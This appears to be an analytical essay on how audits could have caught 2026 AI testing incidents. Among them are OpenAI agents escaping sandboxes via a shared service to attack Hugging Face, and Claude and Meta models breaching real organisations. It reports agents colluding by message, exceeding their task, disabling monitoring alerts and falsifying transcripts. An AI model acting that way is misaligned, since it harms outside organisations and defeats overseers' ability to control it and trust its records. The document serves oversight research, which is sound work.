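The sandboxes would probably have blocked an auditor who tried to open a web address from inside one, as designed. But they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software, and that service could reach the internet. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the service.

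A network diagram would have shown the auditor that the shared service had a route out, and that agents meant to work separately all used it. It couldn't have shown the unknown flaws. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but an expert would still have had to judge whether this setup could hold against models that were unusually good at finding flaws. METR's public June report on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was already a reason to doubt that it could.

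Another weakness was that the test, ExploitGym, included 198 tasks (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The benchmark's creators say that some may be impossible. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An auditor could have counted the unsolved tasks from the logs in an afternoon. It would have been harder to foresee that agents who rarely give up might respond to an impossible task by looking for a way out of the sandbox.

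### Warnings that staff recorded and answered

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages through the shared service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

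The service failed on 4 July under the agents' load. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about, and on 6 July told the software's maker about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI didn't connect them to the attack until 20 July, a day after another alert and four days after Hugging Face announced a breach.

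An auditor of incident response would probably have been satisfied with the file on the July outage. An alert fired, and staff investigated promptly, repaired the fault and notified the supplier within a day. The June file would also have shown an alert, an investigation and a decision, so a compliance review that checked whether staff had followed up each alert could have passed both.

OpenAI had the alerts but didn't recognize what they meant. Responders treated the July outage as damage to a service and repaired it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the outage didn't grasp that agents had been communicating with one another, or why it mattered. June's responders had already noted the messages, so an auditor who read the June and July files together might have made the connection. But an annual audit would have had to fall within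 a two-week window to prevent the attack.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that is easier to check. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. An auditor can compare the time of each page with the time of each pause. The June alert was genuine, so the rule would have stopped that run if OpenAI had ranked the alert among the most severe. Ranking alerts still takes judgment, and a company that dislikes interruptions could rank fewer alerts as severe.

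### Monitoring that didn't cover the tests

Before July, OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct in many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations in this incident. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing a list of evaluations with a list of monitored activity. A compliance review would have made that comparison only if OpenAI had promised to monitor evaluations.

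OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That probably overstates how early the monitor would have caught it, because OpenAI improved the monitor using findings from the investigation of this incident. But even a mediocre monitor would have been better than none. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools.

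Monitoring coverage may not be enough either. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An auditor who confirms that a monitor is on should also check whether the monitored model can turn it off.

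Agents also tampered with the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. These falsifications were small and obvious, but the investigators couldn't rule out that some agents had altered logs afterwards. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

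An auditor of AI tests therefore has to distrust records that staff or the model itself could have altered. The auditor could ask for copies from a system that the agents can't reach.

### One contractor and several developers

Anthropic began searching its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking ability, provided the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

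Here the isolation setting itself was wrong, and a single attempt to connect to the internet from the test machine would have revealed it. Interviews and documents would have misled the auditor, since neither company knew about the open connection and, according to the written instructions, there was none. Sampling the transcripts would also have been a poor method, because a random sample of 60 runs had about one chance in 400 of including any of the six. An auditor would have needed to sample about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance.

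| Method | What an auditor would have learned before July |
|---|---|
| Ask Anthropic or Irregular | That the models had no internet access |
| Read the models' instructions | The same |
| Sample 60 transcripts | Almost certainly nothing about the six runs |
| Try to connect from the test machine | That the connection was open |

A compliance review would have caught the mistake only if it had covered the contractor's machines. Anthropic admits that both companies could have checked every internet path beforehand, watched the logs as tests ran, or reviewed transcripts more thoroughly. These checks are mostly routine, and finding the fault required little expert judgment.

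The models' behaviour is harder to assess. They mistook real companies for part of a test. Claude Opus 4.7 later realised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. An outside expert might put more weight on the four runs in which Opus 4.7 kept going.

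In August Meta disclosed a similar breach by its Muse Spark model. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Irregular told the BBC that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular said there were no current open issues and that no model had escaped from a sandbox.

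One faulty setup at a contractor thus exposed several developers. If each developer's auditor had assumed that an independent testing firm ran a secure environment, they would all have missed the fault, but one inspection of the contractor could have protected every client. Frontier AI policies often call for more outside testing, which brings in expertise but also adds environments that someone has to inspect.

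### Australian government websites

California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The access became public only after the attack on Hugging Face, so outsiders didn't know of it for at least three weeks.

Checking the settings might have revealed the problem if the agents were not allowed to browse the web, in which case this resembles the other failures of isolation. If they were allowed, every setting could have been correct, and the fault would lie in what the agents did with legitimate access. Records of outbound traffic might then show visits to a government site, but an intrusion and a visit to a public page can look alike in a list of addresses. To tell them apart, someone would have to read the agent's transcript,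 and would first need a reason to choose that transcript.

### The model that OpenAI held back

Alignment evaluations rely on judgment, and one appears to have worked in September. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

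The agents in July had failed to stay within scope. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and joined it anyway. A login policy or an access list can't reveal that tendency in a model. To test for it, staff had to devise situations that could lead the model to overstep, and decide what counted as overstepping and how often was too often.

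An auditor who checked only sign-offs would have found much the same record of a test, a report and a decision by someone with authority, whether or not OpenAI released the model. The protection depended on how good the test was and whether OpenAI was willing to act on the result.

But holding back a release does not protect the public from harm a model causes before release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so no release review would have stopped the attack. OpenAI's remedies include alignment evaluations for models it uses only internally, which suggests that its earlier evaluations had not covered them well enough.

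### The cases compared

| Case | Safeguard | Would a record or setting have shown the weakness beforehand? | Would a compliance review have looked there? | Missing judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Isolation of tests | Partly: the shared service had a route out, but its flaws were unknown | Probably, and it might have passed the sandbox | Whether the design could hold against skilled hacking models |
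| Same | Response to warnings | Yes: dated alerts and the decision to continue | Yes, but mainly to see whether staff had responded | Whether cooperation between agents was a reason to stop |
| Same | Monitoring of reasoning | Yes: evaluations missing from the monitored list | Only if OpenAI had promised to monitor them | Which activities needed monitoring most |
| Anthropic, from April | Isolation at a contractor | Yes: one attempted connection | Only if it included the contractor | Little |
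| Meta, disclosed in August | Same | Yes, if the fault was the same | Same | Little |
| OpenAI and Australian websites, June (alleged) | Isolation or monitoring | Perhaps, in traffic records | Uncertain | What agents with web access should be allowed to do |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Alignment tests, which worked | No: the weakness was in the model's behaviour | Only to confirm that tests took place | None: staff made the judgment and acted on it |

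Most of the failed safeguards had a part that an auditor could have checked, and the effort would have been small compared with the damage. Isolation and monitoring coverage mattered a great deal, which is evidence against the simplest form of the protection claim. The incidents also show that the two kinds of safeguard depend on each other, because developers can't safely run the expert evaluations that might reveal a dangerous model unless the test environment is secure.

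The cases offer less support for compliance reviews. A review limited to what a company had promised could have skipped the contractor and the unmonitored evaluations, and accepted OpenAI's handling of its alerts. Nothing in the cases supports the displacement claim, but they are a poor test of it because compulsory audits had not begun.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK, he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and by allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. He also claims that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, which in California is a harm affecting a community or a considerable number of people.

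These duties differ in how easily an outsider could verify them. From logs, they can largely determine whether agents entered a system without permission. To decide whether OpenAI misled the public, a court can compare the company's statements with its records, but it must also judge what people would have understood from the statements. The nuisance claim depends almost entirely on judgment, because the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

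*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The alerts of May, June and July support that, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. OpenAI can answer that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents used flaws nobody knew of. But a court could find that some kind of escape was foreseeable even if those particular flaws were not.

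OpenAI replied publicly that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents act against instructions. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed breaches, which gives the comparison with other labs some support. The comparison is weaker on prior warnings, because Anthropic says that neither it nor its contractor knew of the open connection, while OpenAI staff had seen agents misbehave and let the tests continue.

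The state wants court orders, the return of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents OpenAI reported to the state as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count differently, but the orders and the return of profits probably matter more to OpenAI. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

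Bonta also cites what OpenAI disclosed about itself, including the agents that could disable monitoring. A company might conclude that it is safer to write down less, as some employers in New York withheld unfavourable bias audits. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. But if a state never acted on companies' disclosures, companies would have little reason to fix what they found.

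### How far the cases can be trusted

There are few cases, and some are not independent. Three rows of the table concern a single attack, and Irregular attributes the Anthropic and Meta breaches to the same fault. OpenAI told California of about 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but only a handful are public in any detail. Those may be the most serious or just the ones that affected outsiders. A fair comparison would also include tests in which the same safeguards held, but the number of those is unknown.

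The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The alert of 27 June stands out now because of what happened two weeks later, but OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its staff handled that month. If there were 100 and only one preceded a serious incident, a rule of always stopping would have interrupted 99 harmless runs. That might be justified for tests of hacking ability, but a responder in June had to decide without knowing which alert would precede an incident. The judgments in the table's last column also benefit from hindsight.

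The companies also supplied nearly all of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope of their work excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, though the investigators say they noted in the report any redaction important to their conclusions. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read transcripts from an incident in which that model had taken part. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Irregular's account examines only one of the incidents at Anthropic, The Record notes.

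Disclosure also depends on whether developers search for incidents. Anthropic found its six runs because it searched after another company's announcement, and the two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have had no incidents to report and would not appear in the table. An auditor could at least use records to establish whether a developer had searched, how many runs the search covered, and what the developer did with the results.

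## Methods for making expert judgment easier to check

It takes an expert to judge whether a developer searched well for incidents. Evaluators and researchers have proposed several ways to turn part of that judgment into facts that a second auditor can look up. These methods work better for checking honesty and consistency than for judging whether a test was worth running.

### Plans written before the results

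Before testing, a developer writes a pre-registered evaluation plan that states which tasks it will run, how it will elicit the model's abilities, how it will score doubtful attempts, and which result would lead it to add safeguards. The auditor gets the plan in advance and later compares it with the logs, which takes patience but little expertise.

Pre-registration prevents a developer from choosing its method after seeing the scores. Suppose a model is dangerous enough to cross the developer's threshold, but each way of running and scoring the test has a 30% chance of missing this. A developer that tries five independent ways and reports the most reassuring result has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of getting one below the threshold. Five ways of scoring the same transcripts would give correlated results, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 30%. Scoring the same runs differently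 can still change the result a lot, as METR found when it got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from a single set of runs.

Experts still have to judge whether the plan was good, and a strict plan can make elicitation worse. Testers often learn what works by trying things, and a team held to its list may stop too early. A better plan would set a minimum and let testers go beyond it, as long as they report planned and unplanned work separately. When Anthropic replaced the autonomy tests in its policy with ones it thought better, it would have had to record the date and reason for the change under such a plan, and an expert could have assessed the reason.

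### Repeating a sample of the tests

Auditors don't need to repeat every evaluation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they reproduce a sample of a company's internal evaluations to verify that staff ran them as described, which can expose cherry-picked results. If a developer ran 40 evaluations and misreported four, an auditor who repeated ten at random would have a 70% chance of including at least one of the four.

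The auditor also needs a rule for how close their result must be to the company's to count as a match. Suppose the company's run solved 20 of 100 tasks and the auditor's run solved 27. If all the tasks are about equally hard, two runs of an unchanged model would differ by at least that much roughly a quarter of the time. If the auditor sets the tolerance beforehand, they can report a match or a mismatch without arguing about it afterwards.

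An auditor can't tell from either result whether the tasks resembled the real danger, or whether the model recognised both runs as tests. OpenAI has also used methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how the company evaluates and interprets risk. These reviews address the larger question of whether the evaluation methods are sound, but the reviewers' conclusion is again an opinion.

### Questions the developer never sees

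Keeping a test set private removes the doubt that a model, or the people training it, saw the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study as strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. MINT Lab's research digest, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), notes that the study's abstract refers to "substantial instances" and doesn't give that fraction. *Double Blind Evals* also cites a 2026 finding that leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models, which would make the problem worse for frontier models.

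Keeping test questions secret makes their faults harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems and the tests. Few people can do that with a private set, so an evaluator could keep using bad questions for years. A second group of experts could review the questions in confidence. Another option is BenchRisk, a benchmark-rating tool that Sean McGregor developed at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. Brundage suggests in *The Launch of AVERI* that auditors could use it to vouch for the quality of a company's internal tests without disclosing their contents.

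### Reporting standards

AEF-1 is the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that AVERI helped found. STREAM is a standard for what developers should disclose about evaluations in their model reports. Readers can use such standards to check whether a report contains what they need, such as how long the testers had and what access they got. For example, AEF-1's guidance on testing time lets any reader see that SecureBio's four days with Astra were short.

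An expert has to judge whether four days were too few for that model, or whether the missing time hid anything. A complete report can also describe a poor test. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard." He wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would cover, for example, when companies should let auditors see how they trained a model and whether auditors should work on company laptops.

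### Tying the evidence to the real system

These methods don't help if the developer gives auditors one model and customers another. Brundage and colleagues propose statistical signatures, which compare how the two models respond. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the auditor has to compare how often each answer appears. If the audited model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the public one 60%, 50 attempts on each would probably be too few to show the difference, but 1,000 would show it clearly. The auditor should query the public model from ordinary accounts, in case the developer treats known auditors differently.

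A mismatch proves that something changed, but an expert has to judge whether the change matters. A match doesn't rule out other changes, because a developer can keep the same model but change the filter in front of it or give it new tools.

Tamper-evident logs let an auditor check whether anyone has altered past records. Each new entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The auditor keeps the latest fingerprint somewhere the company can't reach, so nobody can rebuild the whole chain without the auditor noticing. Such a log would have helped Wijk and colleagues, who couldn't rule out that OpenAI's agents had altered records after the Hugging Face attack. It would not have helped them detect entries that were false when the agents wrote them, or events that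 nobody logged.

### Trials of secure enclaves

Evaluators have trouble keeping their test questions secret from the developer when the model is private. The developer's ordinary service receives the questions in plain text, and developers almost never hand over their weights. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The enclave also produces a signed hash of the software it is running.

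In a double-blind evaluation, both sides check that hash against the software they agreed on. The developer then sends its encrypted weights to the enclave, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, returns the results to the evaluator and shuts down. The software also lets each side hide code from the other, provided the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

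OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds such software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's secret tests. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfer and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent almost all the time reaching agreement. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined acknowledges that the trial missed its central milestone because neither side had entrusted a real secret to the enclave.

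In a summer 2026 pilot, AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. Trask and colleagues, using earlier measurements of the chip, put the added computing cost of the encryption at less than 5%.

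The guarantee depends on the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not colluding against the user, and in this pilot the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. MINT Lab lists further gaps from the technical report: Google's own services signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running, outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to compare it, and AVERI agreed to proceed although some of Google's code was closed to inspection. The set-up therefore protects well against an accidental leak into training data but less well against a company determined to look, though nobody has suggested that Google tried.

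Scale is another limit. The pilot's model fitted on one graphics chip, but the largest models need several at once. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) noted that enclaves of this type did not support that. The pilot also left open how users can verify that they are talking to the model the auditor tested, and the paper's own prototype lets them do so.

Even with an enclave, the quality of the questions and the grading depends entirely on experts. Only AVERI graded the model's answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published no score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. Google never saw the answers, so it had no direct way to check AVERI's grading for mistakes.

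### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort these methods into four AI Assurance Levels by how much an auditor has to take on trust. They estimated the costs loosely, "with very high uncertainty", and gave the readiness dates in January 2026.

| Level | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
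| 2, moderate | Months, with some access to model internals, samples of logs and training data, and interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the auditors' own monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
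| 4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Wholly new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Access and expertise are probably bigger obstacles than money, since a first-level audit would cost about 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest company that Illinois's law covers. First-level work is common as of December 2026, but some of it, such as SecureBio's four days of work, falls short of the description of that level.

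Methods for the second level exist only in part. METR's pilot at four companies in early 2026 covered AI agents in internal use, and outside researchers have since examined OpenAI's monitoring code. But the date Brundage and colleagues gave depends on investment in standard methods and in protocols for protecting company secrets, and OpenAI says embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company, still have no standards. The third level looks unlikely by early 2027. It requires continuous access to internal communications about safety and payment from someone other than the audited company, and the fullest arrangements at OpenAI lack at least the continuous access. The enclave pilot on a single chip is an early step towards one component of the fourth level.

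### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms in more detail.

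| Assessor | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI picks the staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
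| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Three of the assessments look at what happens during training, which tests of a finished model can miss. Apollo has argued that a model may start scheming partway through training and later lose the visible signs of it. MINT Lab describes an experiment in which Apollo took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during its training, trained them a little further, and put them in a scenario about breaking a promise. A late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. The experiment shows that behaviour changed during training, but not that signs of scheming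 disappeared before release. An auditor might therefore want the intermediate versions, which only the developer has.

The agreements concentrate on alignment, perhaps the hardest area to judge, which runs against the worry that audits favour whatever is easiest to check. However, thezvi complains that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so a compliance auditor could still add something that these four assessors won't.

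The rules on publication, by contrast, limit what Apollo can report. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could check the logs and publish the finding. But if the engineer says that colleagues are afraid to delay a launch, logs can't settle it, and if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined. Findings about settings are therefore more likely to reach the public than findings about safety culture.

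These terms improve on an earlier trial. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Both had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Although finding the flaws took experts, verifying the fixes should be much easier, because an auditor can repeat the same attack and see whether it fails.

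### Objections to the arrangement, and OpenAI's replies

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI controls too much of what the assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessing team and chooses which staff they can interview. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, argues that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

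OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it has a process for giving them statements about what they learn informally. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says assessors get some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. CNA reports that companies also fear an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival. This is a fair reason to control documents and devices, but a weaker reason to require approval for each conversation, since the assessors already have access to unreleased models.

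Who pays the auditor also matters, as the factory audits in Gujarat showed. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of their models, and it took no payment for the Gemini pilot. Some ties remain, since half of the thirty people who wrote the pilot's technical report list Google as an affiliation. According to MINT Lab, Brundage has suggested pooling money from the whole industry, or letting companies pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Having turned down that much money, Goodfire may not need to please OpenAI, but it might still hope for a later offer.

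The pool of experts is also small. Staff from Apollo, METR and Transluce all co-wrote the framework of assurance levels with Brundage. METR has also examined systems at Anthropic, Google and Meta, so a blind spot in its methods could affect several developers, as the faulty set-up at Irregular did. But an evaluator that works across companies can build expertise that no single developer has a reason to pay for. Evaluators can use AI agents to review more material, but Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that the agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

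The sharpest criticism of the November terms comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi, and they were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. They see the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

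The three have inside knowledge and a grievance. Readers can test their claim about access against the published terms, which do fall well short of an employee's access. Outsiders can't settle from the terms whether the dismissals were justified, and thezvi doesn't try to. Whether or not they were justified, the dismissals could affect the assessments, because an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may say little in an approved interview. An auditor could count the interviews that assessors requested and OpenAI refused, but would have no record of what interviewees left out.
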